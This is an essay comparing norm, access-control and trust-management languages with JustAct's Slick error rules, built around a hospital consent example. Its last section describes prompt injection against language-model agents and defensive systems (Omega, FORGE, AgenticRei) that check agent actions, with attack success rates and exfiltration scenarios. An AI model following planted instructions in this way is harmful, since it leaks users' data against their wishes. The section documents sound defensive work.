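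The idea of a power comes from legal theory, particularly the 1913 work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. It is central to FLINT, the framework for interpreting legal texts on which eFLINT is based. Van Gessel and Goossens explain in *Formalizing flint* that FLINT describes when an official may respond to an act, for instance by issuing a fine, and what changes as a result, rather than stating that the act is forbidden. Slick has no keyword for powers, but an agreement can create them. If nobody may read data1 without Amy's authorisation, she has the power to permit it, although JustAct gives her no power to withdraw that permission.

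### Blocking a violation or responding to it

Regimentation, the strictest form of ex-ante enforcement, makes violations impossible. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with regulated enforcement, in which agents can break a norm but may face a sanction. Some languages support both, such as the one in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues), which combines regimentation with monitoring and sanctions.

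Yan and colleagues object that regimentation limits the agents' autonomy. This objection seems weak for medical records, because the hospital has little reason to preserve Dan's freedom to read scans without consent. A better objection is that regimentation can't deal with failures to act. A library can refuse to lend a book, but once it has lent one, it can't ensure that the borrower returns it.

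Error rules resemble regimentation but apply to policies rather than actions. An error rule can ensure that no valid policy contains a forged consent. If the server sends Dan the file, he can still read it, but he will have acted without a justification.

### Consent as a duty in eFLINT

A duty in eFLINT has a holder, who must do something, and a claimant, to whom the holder owes it. Esterhuyse gives a version of the consent requirement with a deadline, slightly simplified here:

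```
Duty get-consent
  Holder accessor  Claimant subject  Related to access
  Violated when Not(consents(subject, access))
    && current.time > access.time + 10
```

Another clause, not shown here, creates the duty whenever somebody accesses data about a person. If Dan opens Amy's X-rays at time 5, he has a duty to Amy to get her consent. He violates it if she still hasn't consented after time 15.

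So Dan may read first and ask for consent later, whereas an error rule that requires consent makes his payload invalid if he doesn't already have it. Asking later might be acceptable when treating an unconscious patient, but not in a research study. To require consent beforehand, an eFLINT author can make it a condition of the act of reading. If Dan reads anyway, the interpreter reports a violation and continues.

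Naming a claimant also makes clear that Dan has failed Amy in particular, and that she is therefore the one entitled to complain. The `says` facts in an invalid Slick policy identify only the error rule's author, who may be the hospital or the consortium rather than the person the rule protects.

Duties also matter because an agent can violate one while taking only permitted actions. Esterhuyse showed this by translating eFLINT into Clingo, an answer-set solver. In the example, whoever accesses a dataset must notify its controllers within ten time steps. The solver searched for a violated duty in scenarios of up to 1,000 states where agents took only permitted actions. It first found none because nothing in the model made time pass, so no deadline arrived. Once each new state also advanced the clock, it found violations, including one in which Dan accesses the X-rays and fails to notify Amy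 by time 11.

The thesis also compares the new Clingo-based interpreter with the original one on 108 pairs of a specification and a scenario. Most are small tests written by hand, and the largest formalises the data-sharing agreement of a Dutch consortium. The two interpreters gave equivalent results except in some cases where a conclusion depended on the absence of a fact. For example, one rule makes the administrator the controller of any dataset that has no other controller. After Amy took control of the X-rays, the original interpreter still counted the administrator as a controller, so Bob had to notify both of them. Renaming the type `user` to `agent` changed whether Bob had to notify the administrator, because the order of evaluation depended on the alphabetical order of the names.

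Esterhuyse measured speed as the median of ten runs. The new interpreter ranged from 25 times as fast as the original to 49% slower. The benchmarks are mostly arithmetic, such as finding prime numbers, so they don't show how well either interpreter would handle a hospital's rules. The tests give good reason to prefer the new interpreter's treatment of "not", but they don't show whether people can write duties that match the law.

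### Grades of compliance in AOPL

AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, dates from 2008. Its designers, Gelfond and Lobo, wanted to judge what agents had already done. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APJA*, adapted it for an agent that plans its own actions. The consent requirement could look like this in AOPL:

```
d1: normally ¬permitted(read(dan, xrays))
r1: permitted(read(dan, xrays)) if consents(amy, dan)
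r2: obl(delete(dan, xrays))
      if withdraws(amy, dan), has(dan, xrays)
```

The word `normally` marks a defeasible rule, which can have exceptions. The other two rules are strict, and a strict rule overrides any defeasible rule that conflicts with it. Reading is therefore forbidden until Amy consents. If two defeasible rules conflict, the author can state which one takes priority.

An action is strongly compliant if the policy expressly permits it and non-compliant if the policy expressly forbids it. If the policy does neither, the action is weakly compliant. Copying the scans would be weakly compliant, because no rule mentions copying. JustAct has no such middle category. One might be useful for exchanging data, since a careful agent could ask before doing something the rules don't cover.

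An AOPL policy can also oblige an agent to take an action that the policy forbids. For example, a rule about keeping research data might forbid the deletion that r2 requires. Meyer and Inclezan added constraints that reject such contradictory policies. Like error rules, these constraints restrict what policy authors may write rather than what agents may do.

Rule r2 covers the case that JustAct misses, because Dan breaks it by doing nothing. But the rule has no deadline, so Dan is non-compliant at every time step until he deletes the scans. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes a planning system that does have deadlines. In that system, taking one action can oblige an agent to take another within a set time, and breaking a norm carries a penalty.

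Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, added penalties to AOPL and tested how they affect an agent's plans. An earlier planner's emergency mode ignored the policy and chose the plan with the fewest steps. The new planner adds up penalty points for the rules a plan breaks. In an emergency, it prioritises saving time over avoiding penalties, and otherwise it does the reverse. In one driving scenario, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding and entering a closed road, while the ordinary plan takes 67 units and incurs none.

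The comparison of the new and old planners used 14 scenarios about crossing a building with locked doors and fires, and 13 about driving through a small grid of streets. Running times were averaged over ten runs. In the building, the new planner took less than half a second and the old one two to four seconds. In traffic, the new planner took between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds, while the old one always took less than two, partly because it did less to choose good speeds. Later changes brought the new planner's times down to between 2.6 and 6 seconds.

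In six of the traffic scenarios, the old planner's emergency plan had fewer steps than the new planner's. Tummala and Inclezan attribute this to the new planner's stopping for pedestrians and school buses. Penalties alone wouldn't make it stop, because in an emergency saving time outweighs any number of penalty points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore added a constraint that discards every plan that breaks a rule protecting people. In one scenario, the resulting plan drives at 85 miles per hour where the limit is 25, then stops for pedestrians.

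Penalties seem to suit norms that an agent may trade off against its goals, while a norm that must always hold needs something closer to an error rule. The study involves a single agent, and its designers chose the points for illustration. No other agent detects violations or collects penalties, so the results show how a planner responds to penalties it assumes will apply, but not whether penalties would deter a peer.

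### Failure or obligation in NPL

Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*, address software that runs whole organisations of agents. Their approach rests on a small normative programming language, NPL, in which a norm leads either to a failure or to an obligation. Yan and colleagues later added separate rules for sanctions. In the extended language, the consent requirement and a duty to delete could look like this:

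```
norm n1: reads(R, xrays) & not consents(amy, R)
  -> fail(no_consent(R)).

norm n2: withdraws(amy, R) & has(R, xrays)
  -> obligation(R, true, deleted(R, xrays), '7 days')
     if unfulfilled: sr1(R).

sanction-rule sr1(R) : not emergency(R)
  -> sanction(R, suspended).
```

Norm n1 regiments consent, so the platform that runs the organisation blocks any reading without consent. Norm n2 creates an obligation with four parts: the agent it binds, the condition under which it stays in force (here always true), the result the agent must achieve, and the deadline. The obligation ends as fulfilled or unfulfilled, or as inactive if the condition stops holding. If it is unfulfilled, the sanction rule suspends the reader, except in an emergency.

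One of the language's examples shows why it needs both outcomes. The example sets a minimum and a maximum number of agents for a task. If too many agents sign up, the norm leads to failure, because the platform can turn away an extra agent. If too few sign up, the platform can't supply the missing ones, so the norm obliges an agent to sign up within an hour.

Of the norms considered here, n1 is the closest to an error rule. But n1 applies to a record the platform keeps, from which Dan can't leave anything out, while `error` applies to a policy he puts together.

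Norm n2 still doesn't specify whether a reader who misses the deadline has to delete the scans. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) calls an obligation perdurant if it remains in force after a violation. The obligation to delete should presumably be perdurant. But in NPL `unfulfilled` is a final state, so late deletion would need another norm.

Somebody also has to carry out the sanctions. In an example from Yan and colleagues, Alice misses a three-second deadline and incurs a fine, which Bob has two seconds to apply. If he doesn't, the sanction under another rule is his removal from the system, but no norm in the example obliges anyone to remove him. A chain of sanctions like this has to end with a person or program that the others trust to act.

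The table compares the rules above with an error rule that requires consent.

| Rule | Dan reads the scans without consent | Dan keeps the scans after Amy withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| eFLINT duty | Violation once the deadline passes | Violation, if the authors add a duty to delete |
| AOPL rules | Non-compliant, with penalty points if the authors set them | Non-compliant at every step until he deletes them |
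| NPL norms | The platform blocks the reading | Unfulfilled after seven days, then a sanction |
| Slick error rule | No valid payload, so the reading is forbidden | Nothing |

### Who writes the rules in KAoS and Rei

KAoS, a set of services for controlling software agents, dates from the early 2000s and had military and space applications. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues say that administrators write its policies with a graphical tool and that trusted software can add others. A policy can permit, forbid or require an action by one agent, a class of agents, or all the agents in a group or place. One example policy, from an experiment for DARPA, the American defence research agency, forbids members of a headquarters to send unencrypted messages to outsiders.

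A KAoS policy applies to agents even if they haven't accepted it or don't know about it, because the platform blocks forbidden actions wherever it can. For Bradshaw and colleagues, this distinguishes policies from norms, which agents adopt for themselves and others enforce with incentives. JustAct falls between the two. Its rules are explicit and its agents can change them at any time, as in KAoS, but the agents have to accept an agreement and can still break it.

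KAoS can also resolve conflicts between policies. If one policy permits an action and another forbids it, the software compares the priorities that users have assigned and rewrites the lower-ranking policy just enough to remove the conflict. If the priorities don't resolve it, the software refers the conflict to the administrator. The hospitals and the institute have no common administrator, and Slick doesn't rank their error rules.

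Rei, a policy language that Lalana Kagal and colleagues developed in the same period, gives agents more influence over one another. It has permissions, prohibitions and obligations, as well as dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. Agents can also send messages to delegate permissions to one another and revoke them, but only as far as the governing policy allows. AgenticRei, a recent system for agents built on language models, develops this approach further.

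### What an error rule cannot do

An error rule can't punish inaction. Suppose the agreement contains this rule:

```
error if institute keeps xrays and today day30.
```

Nothing happens on day 30 because the institute has no reason to submit a payload that includes the fact that it keeps the scans. Deadlines fail for the same reason. An agreement can state the date, as in the earlier example of daily authorisations, but the deadline can pass without anyone acting.

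An error rule also can't specify what follows a breach. An author can write `dan owes fine if dan breaches.`, but in JustAct the resulting fact doesn't oblige Dan to pay or anyone to collect. `error` has no degrees of severity, so a missing signature makes a policy just as invalid as a forged consent.

The agents can get round some of this by making a duty a condition of later permissions. Suppose each institute has to send the hospital a monthly report on how it used the scans. The agreement for June could include these rules:

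```
error if Reader reads Data
  and not hospital says (Reader reported may).
error if Speaker says (Other says Fact).
```

Leaving aside the loophole for unknown facts, the institute can't justify reading any more data until the hospital confirms that it has May's report. The rule has to require a confirmation rather than the absence of a complaint, because the institute would leave a complaint out of its justification.

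This workaround works reasonably well for an institute that reads new data every week. It fails when the agent with the duty wants nothing more from the others. An institute that has finished its study loses nothing by keeping the scans, so the workaround doesn't help with deletion, the case that most needs it. Duties on the hospital are also difficult. If the hospital must tell Amy about a leak within three days, the agreement could forbid its later work until she confirms that it has told her, but then a patient who doesn't answer could stop that work.

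The workaround also gives the hospital a new way to block the institute, by not confirming a report it has received. The agreement can't require the hospital to confirm, because that would be another obligation to act.

To treat inaction as a violation, JustAct would need obligations that agents can't leave out, a shared clock, and a record of who did what by when. The obligations would fit naturally in the agreements, which the agents already synchronise. eFLINT's duties and violations could serve as a model.

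The record would be harder to provide, because a message that arrives late could overturn an auditor's conclusion that Dan didn't delete the scans. The agents could require Dan to prove the deletion by the deadline instead, but a signed promise wouldn't show that he had destroyed every copy.

### Restrictions without a norm-giver

Norm languages can express more than these rules about what agents owe one another, but they usually rely on an authority to decide which norms apply. In KAoS this is an administrator, and in NPL it is whoever programs the organisation. AOPL policies, as Meyer and Inclezan use them, govern one agent, whose controller also decides how strictly it must comply. Several people can contribute to an eFLINT specification, but the standard language doesn't protect one person's duties from another person's changes.

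With error rules, any contributor can restrict the others by attaching a condition to a message they need, such as Amy's authorisation. The contributor does not have to persuade an administrator to adopt a norm. Error rules are therefore particularly useful to parties who have something that others want but no authority over them, as is common when organisations exchange data.

A Slick rule restricts other agents only to the extent that they need something from its author, whereas a norm in KAoS or NPL applies to everyone in its scope. Agents still have to negotiate a common agreement if a rule should protect every patient, including those who never write Slick rules.

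## How do these rules differ from access-control languages and policy engines?

A hospital that wants to keep Dan from accessing Amy's X-rays would normally use a policy engine, software that checks requests against rules and returns a decision such as allow or deny. The application that holds the X-rays sends each request to the engine and enforces the decision. The rules are separate from the application's code, so the hospital can read and change them without changing the code.

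Three languages show how differently such engines can work. XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS, dates from 2003. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine. OPA's *Introduction* describes the engine as general-purpose, with uses from web services to software deployment. Cedar is a newer language from Amazon Web Services.

### From a request to a decision

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) divides the handling of an access request among several components. For example, Dan's program might request a scan.

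1. The policy enforcement point, which guards the scans, intercepts the request.
2. A context handler translates the request into a standard form, with Dan as the subject, the scan as the resource and reading as the action.
3. The policy decision point finds the policies that cover such a request. If they depend on something the request leaves out, such as Dan's employer, the context handler fetches it from a policy information point, for example a staff database.
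4. The decision point evaluates the rules. Each rule has an effect, Permit or Deny, which it produces only if its condition holds. A combining algorithm turns the separate results into one decision.
5. The enforcement point releases the scan or refuses.

In XACML, a decision can come with obligations, which are operations the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision, such as emailing a patient when a doctor changes the record. An enforcement point that can't carry out an obligation attached to a Permit must refuse access. These obligations don't bind Dan's institute, so they don't help if it fails to delete a scan a year later.

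OPA and Cedar cover only the decision. The application sends the request and the relevant data, and has to enforce the answer itself.

### Who writes the rules

XACML allows for several authors. Amy might set some conditions for disclosing her records, and the hospital others. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that no longer depends on the XML format, has an example with four rules about patient records:

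- Patients may read their own records.
- Parents and guardians may read the records of children under 16.
- A patient's primary care physician may write to the medical parts, provided the patient gets an email.
- Administrators may neither read nor write the medical parts.

Different administrators may write these rules independently, but someone has to decide whose rules the engine loads and how it combines them, and that person has final authority.

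In Rego and Cedar, the application's developers usually write the rules. They can also load rules from other people, but a rule's effect doesn't normally depend on who wrote it.

### When no rule applies

OASIS gives the example of a company, Medi Corp, whose only rule permits anyone with a company email address to do anything. Bart Simpson, who has a different address, asks to read his own medical record. The rule doesn't apply to him, so the decision is NotApplicable rather than Permit or Deny. A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses access, while a permit-biased one grants it. The standard doesn't define what a third kind does in this case.

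The XACML standard isn't quite consistent here. Its security chapter requires enforcement points to refuse access without an explicit Permit, but it refers to the section that defines permit-biased enforcement points, which can grant access without one. In *The Logic of XACML*, Ramli, Nielson and Nielson give a formal definition and blame misinterpretations on the standard's use of English prose.

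In Rego, if no rule for `allow` applies, the result is undefined, which is neither true nor false. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows the usual remedy, the line `default allow := false`. Cedar needs no such line because it refuses every request that no policy permits. JustAct has the opposite default, because an agreement without rules lets an actor justify anything.

### When one rule allows and another denies

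In XACML, the policy author chooses a combining algorithm. Deny-overrides returns Deny if any result is Deny, and permit-overrides does the same for Permit. First-applicable returns the result of the first rule that applies. Only-one-applicable returns an error result called Indeterminate if more than one policy applies.

The choice determines how much power each rule author has. With deny-overrides, anyone who can add a rule can block everybody, as Anton could if every Slick statement counted automatically. With permit-overrides, they can let everybody in. An engine's owner therefore has to control who can write the rules.

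*Requirements for a Policy-Enforceable Agent Architecture* (Breaux and Niehaus, 2005) suggests that when two rules clash, the one with lower priority stops applying where they overlap. If nobody has set priorities, the people responsible for the two policies negotiate.

Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying, so authors have to program the outcome themselves:

```
default allow := false

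allow if {
  input.user in data.consents[input.scan]
  not suspended
}

suspended if input.user in data.suspended_users
```

Here a suspension overrides consent. But when Rego has several `allow` rules, satisfying any one of them is enough, so a colleague can add another rule without the last condition and let suspended users in.

Rego does reject one kind of addition. If two files each set a default for the same rule, OPA reports an error, as Styra's *multiple default rules name found* explains. So one author's line can make another's unacceptable, much as a Slick error rule can. But the language determines which lines conflict, and authors can't add their own requirements to those it sets.

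In Cedar, a policy that forbids a request always overrides those that permit it. This makes the consent requirement easy to write:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"researchers",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"scans"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"scans"
) unless {
  principal in resource.patient.readers
};
```

The first policy lets researchers read scans. The second forbids anyone from reading a scan unless the patient has put them on a list of readers. The hospital's records supply the list, so Dan can't forge consent by writing a rule.

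This version lets every researcher read a scan if somebody uploads it without recording whose it is. The second policy looks for the scan's patient, but none is recorded, so its evaluation fails. Cedar ignores policies that fail, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, so only the first policy applies. Slick has a similar weakness, since it accepts a policy when `error` is unknown.

Cedar's users can close the gap in several ways. A validator can check policies against a schema, which lists the attributes that each kind of thing must have, but this helps only if the hospital's data also fit the schema. Cedar also reports which policies failed, so the application can refuse access if any did. Or the hospital can move the consent condition into the first policy, so that a failure leads to refusal, but then somebody else's `permit` could let Dan in without consent.

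In XACML, the decision point tracks whether a rule that failed to evaluate could have denied access. If it could have, deny-overrides returns Indeterminate instead of Permit.

### What Cedar gains from its limits

Cedar's policies can't contain general loops or define new relations, so evaluation always ends. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe how much easier these limits make it to check the language and its policies. Most of them worked at Amazon, so they were evaluating their own product.

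They modelled Cedar in Lean, a proof checker comparable to Rocq, and proved that:

- if any `forbid` policy applies, Cedar refuses the request
- Cedar never allows a request unless some `permit` policy applies
- the shortcut that skips irrelevant policies never skips one that applies
- a policy that passes the validator doesn't cause certain kinds of error when the data fit the schema.

The Lean model can also run as a program. The team ran it and the Rust implementation on the same random inputs and found nearly two dozen bugs, then several more while working on the proofs. The testing and proofs provide much stronger evidence than JustAct has for Slick, whose Rocq proofs leave the evaluation function undefined.

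Cedar's limits also let software answer questions about all possible requests. A compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a formula or shows that none exist. In one example, a developer of a to-do list application rewrites the policies that stop interns from creating lists. The solver finds a request for which the old and new policies give different results, because the new ones also stop interns from seeing lists they already own.

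Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver can always reach an answer and that answer is always right. By 2024 they had proved this on paper and were working on a proof in Lean. Checking whether a rewritten set of policies was equivalent to the original took 75.1 milliseconds on average in their three example applications.

They also compared Cedar's speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA, an engine that bases permissions on relationships between users and resources. For each data point, they generated 200 sets of data and 500 requests for each set. They timed only the decision, with everything already in memory. Based on median times averaged over the input sizes, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego, depending on the application.

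| Median time in a file-sharing application | 5 users, groups, documents and folders each | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 microseconds | 5 microseconds |
| OpenFGA | 89 microseconds | 219 microseconds |
| Rego | 76 microseconds | 676 microseconds |

The three examples suit Cedar because they depend on groups within groups or folders within folders. Cedar and OpenFGA handle these directly, whereas a Rego policy has to search for the connections. Cutler and colleagues note that Rego scales far better if the application works out the connections beforehand. The OpenFGA developers had also told them that its in-memory storage was mainly for debugging. Even Rego's slowest median is under a millisecond, a delay that hardly matters to a researcher waiting for an X-ray to download.

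For a hospital, the analysis probably matters more than the speed, because a solver can find the kind of mistake that people overlook, such as the shortcuts Amy and Dan could use to get round the hospital agreement. But Cedar's solver considers all requests under fixed policies. To find the shortcuts in JustAct, software would also have to consider every statement an agent might write, and no method can do this for Slick in general. Cutler and colleagues point out that even for plain Datalog, no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent.

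### Decisions based on signed claims

A policy engine works well if its owner can look up everything relevant. But the hospital may not know who works at Dan's institute or whom Amy trusts. In trust management, access depends on signed claims from several parties, and each party decides whose claims to believe.

*Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) extends Datalog for this purpose. Each party has its own program, called a context, and can export statements from it as signed certificates. When another party imports a certificate, Binder puts the author's name and the word `says` in front of the statement.

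Suppose Amy lets Carl give consent for her. After importing one certificate from Amy and one from Carl, the hospital's context contains:

```
may-read(R, xrays) :- amy says consents(R).
amy says consents(R) :- carl says consents(R).
carl says consents(dan).
```

The hospital wrote the first rule, Amy the second and Carl the third. Carl's claim satisfies the condition of Amy's rule when R is `dan`, so `amy says consents(dan)` follows. This satisfies the condition of the hospital's rule, so `may-read(dan, xrays)` follows. The hospital doesn't have to decide whether Carl is trustworthy, because it relies on Amy's decision to trust him.

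In Slick, a message makes its facts true and also records who said them, so the agents need an error rule against forged consent. In Binder, importing a certificate from Dan yields only facts of the form `dan says ...`, which have no effect unless a rule uses them. The hospital can import claims from anybody, but it must state whom it believes about each subject.

In SecPAL, a language whose syntax is closer to English, Amy's delegation would read roughly "Amy says Carl can say R may read xrays". *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2007) defines SecPAL's meaning with just three deduction rules, one of which turns Carl's claim into Amy's. The paper also translates SecPAL into a form of Datalog and shows that evaluation always ends. Amy can control whether Carl may delegate the decision further (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, *SecPAL*).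 Delegation Logic, which Ninghui Li and colleagues developed around the same time as Binder, can also require a set number of parties to agree, such as two out of three doctors.

### Why extra credentials only add permissions

Like plain Datalog, Binder has no `not`, so another certificate can only add conclusions. Many trust-management languages are monotonic in this way. If a certificate gets lost, the hospital may wrongly refuse Dan, but it won't wrongly admit him. Dan also gains nothing by hiding certificates, and the hospital doesn't need to know whether it has seen them all.

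OASIS warns that without this protection, a rule granting access to everyone who isn't a credit risk may admit people it should refuse. This can happen if the database with credit ratings is down, or if privacy controls let applicants hide their ratings. In another example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. When the department merges with one that calls its secretaries administrative assistants, those assistants gain access. OASIS notes that a single administrator can easily avoid such mistakes, but that avoiding them takes special care when several people administer the rules.

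Monotonic languages make it hard for policy writers to rule anything out. Amy might want to accept anyone Carl approves unless they work for an insurer. In Binder she has to require positive evidence instead, such as a university's claim that it employs the reader. That is safer, but it excludes independent researchers. And if the hospital has a second rule for `may-read`, nothing Amy signs can stop Dan from using it to read her scans.

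Some languages relax the restriction a little. Soutei, a trust-management system based on Binder, adds a test for whether two names differ, so Amy can exclude Dan by name from her own rule. This is safe because no later certificate can make two different names the same. SecPAL allows "not" in the question the hospital asks about a request. The hospital can ask whether Dan may read the scans and isn't suspended, which is safe if it keeps the list of suspended users itself. A later version of Delegation Logic includes negation and priorities, so it gives up the guarantee.

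JustAct provides a similar guarantee by letting the actor choose the payload, even though Slick has "not". Unlike a Binder certificate, an error rule attached to Amy's authorisation can also rule out facts that come from other messages in the payload. But error rules that depend on unwelcome information, such as a reader's employer, have the same weakness as the rule about credit risks.

### The four families compared

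The table puts these languages beside norm languages and Slick.

| | Policy engines | Trust management | Norm languages | Slick with JustAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write rules? | Anyone the engine's owner allows | Every party, about its own beliefs | Usually an authority | Every agent, but all must accept an agreement |
| Can rules restrict other rules? | A denial can override a permission | Mostly not | In some languages, through priorities or constraints | Yes, through `error` |
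| Who has to prove what? | The engine's owner collects the facts | The requester presents credentials | Usually a monitor detects violations | The actor presents a payload |
| Is the decision made before or after the act? | Before | Before | Either | After, in the prototype |
| What analysis tools exist? | Cedar's validator and solver, fewer for Rego | Few | Solvers and planners | An interpreter |

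The burden of proof depends on who can be sure of having all the relevant rules. OASIS describes the policies that administrators supply as the complete policy for the requests they cover. An engine can therefore take Amy's objection into account if the objection has reached the hospital. *JustAct* is meant for agents who can't know all the policies, so it puts the burden of proof on the actor.

The timing of the decision is easier to change. The prototype relies on audits, but a hospital's server could require a payload and run the Slick interpreter as its policy decision point before releasing a scan.

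Analysis tools for trust management are scarce partly because few people seem to have used the languages. Soutei's documentation mentions many references to the Binder paper but no real applications. According to the same documentation, in some trust-management systems there is no general way to tell whether even a single-assertion policy authorises any request.

Slick differs most from the other languages in how its rules restrict other rules. Cedar's `forbid` overrides a permission for particular requests, but it can't reject another policy because of what it contains or who wrote it. A hospital could get part of this effect by checking policies before loading them. When Dan submits a Cedar policy, the solver could check whether the enlarged set still refuses every reading without consent, and the hospital could reject his policy if the set fails the check. This analysis would be much better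 than what Slick offers, but the hospital would have to run it for everyone, which brings back the central authority that Slick's designers wanted to avoid. Cutler and colleagues suggest extending Cedar to decentralised authorisation, but leave that to future work.

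## Can agents built on language models bind one another in this way?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by querying a database, sending an email or passing a task to another agent. If the hospital and the institute each ran one, the two agents could discuss Amy's X-rays in plain English. But a promise in English would not bind either agent, because a language model can misread an instruction or follow one that somebody has planted in a document, an attack called prompt injection.

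Many recent systems for controlling such agents therefore keep the rules outside the model, in a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. Four of them, from 2025 and 2026, can apply rules to dealings between agents. In all four, the rules come from users, developers or organisations, so their experiments don't test rules that agents impose on one another.

### Rules about whom an agent may contact

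The simplest rule of this kind lists the agents that another agent may contact. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a platform that runs many agents on one cloud server. In their example, a coordinator agent fetches market data and passes it to an analyst agent. The developer's policy for the coordinator is, slightly simplified:

```
allow_tools :- functionIs("market_data")
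allow_a2a   :- endpointIs(analyst)
```

The coordinator may use one tool and send messages to one agent (`a2a` stands for "agent to agent"). Omega translates such rules into Rego. The part of the platform that carries messages between agents then checks each message and tool call before forwarding it. Rules can also restrict what an agent asks another to do, limit the number of requests, or require the user to confirm each one. The company that supplies an agent registers a policy along with it, the application's developer can add rules, and users submit a policy with each request.

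The designers tested five kinds of attack, with 20 prompts for each and ten runs. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never with one, though stopping one kind relied on asking the user to confirm. The designers wrote a suitable policy for each kind of attack, so the tests provide little evidence about whether people can foresee which rules they will need. The tests also covered only tool calls, so they provide no evidence about rules on messages between agents.

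With the main model in the test, agents made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with a policy in force. Each check took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

### Rules about where an action came from

Often the same action is harmless in one situation and harmful in another. An agent may email an outsider about a public document, but not after reading both a confidential file and a web page that might contain planted instructions. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records every message, tool call and result as an event, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Users write Datalog rules about this record. In the notation of the earlier Datalog examples:

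```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends-on(E, F), tainted(F).
deny(A) :- external-send(A), tainted(A), has-secret(A).
```

Two more rules spread `has-secret` from event to event in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document, then a secret file, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both readings, so it is tainted and has a secret, and FORGE blocks it. If the agent instead sends its findings in a message to a second agent that writes the email, FORGE still blocks the email, because it depends on the message, which depends on the readings.

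A `deny` overrides any `allow`, and a default applies if the rules produce neither. FORGE accepts "not" only where no fact depends on its own absence, so it rejects rules like `x if not x`. Every fact is therefore either true or false, which avoids the difficulty Slick has with an unknown `error`.

The hospital agreement in the JustAct case study had a similar recursive rule, but there the actor described the task. FORGE keeps the record itself, which requires everybody to trust one program that observes all the agents.

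Palumbo and colleagues tried such rules on MALADE, a group of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Before an agent may query the drug-label database of the FDA, the American medicines regulator, a supervisor must have approved that particular agent in its current session:

```
allow(A) :- queries-fda(A), current(E), sent-by(E, fda-handler),
  depends-same-agent(E, Approval), approves-fda-use(Approval),
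  has-role(fda-access).
```

The agents made 40 unauthorised queries over 15 trials without FORGE and none over 15 trials with it. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents asked for approval and tried again. The answers were correct in all 30 trials. With FORGE, the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from $0.059 to $0.071.

FORGE has also been used in OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, to control what agents tell one another. A user called Alex has four agents, one each for private affairs, the manager, the project team and the client, and the policy allows queries in only four of the twelve possible directions between them. When the manager's agent asks whether Alex is free, the private agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments. A rule forbids giving reasons for being unavailable, so FORGE rejects the draft, and the private agent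 rewrites it to give only the times. Another rule stops the project agent from sending results to the client's agent until a vice-president has approved.

The two rules differ in reliability. The approval is a recorded event, so checking for it always gives the same answer. FORGE uses a language model to detect reasons in a draft, and the model can miss them. Palumbo and colleagues describe these cases as worked scenarios and don't measure how often the model errs.

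The largest test of FORGE against prompt injection used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to redirect them. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, and the team ran each one five times. Agents that only received a reminder of the user's request fell for 14.1% of attacks. Adding FORGE's rules reduced this to 0.9%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. That is a large loss for an office assistant, though a hospital might accept it for an agent that handles patient records.

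### Duties that follow from a permission

Both Omega and FORGE decide whether an agent may act, but neither keeps track of what the agent owes afterwards. AgenticRei does. It builds on Rei, the older policy language with obligations and waivers, and one of Rei's creators is among its designers. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the head of information security. Without the technical prefixes, the main rule is:

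```
Perm_InstallSoftware a Permission ;
  actor       AnyActor ;
  action      InstallSoftware ;
  constraint  IsManagedHost ;
  provision   Ob_NotifyCISO .
```

The last line attaches the duty to the permission. When an agent tries to install something, software between the agent and its tools describes the attempt as a subject, an action and a resource, and sends the description to a reasoning engine, which decides whether to permit the action. If it does, AgenticRei registers the duty with a deadline and informs the agent. If the deadline passes without a notification, AgenticRei raises an alert.

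In a longer example, a payments agent may not make a large payment without approval from a named treasury authority. Making the payment creates a duty to file a report with the regulator within 15 days, but a waiver lifts that duty if the recipient belongs to an exempt class. When rules conflict, explicit priorities determine which one applies, and whoever writes the policy can change these priorities like any other rule.

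In the same way, a hospital could attach a duty to delete Amy's X-rays within a year to the permission to read them. JustAct cannot express such a duty. AgenticRei can, but it guarantees only that the duty is recorded. The agent still has to carry it out, and somebody has to judge whether it did. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the recipient of a notification or report could sign a receipt. That could work for reports, but nobody can sign a receipt for a deletion that happened on someone else's computer.

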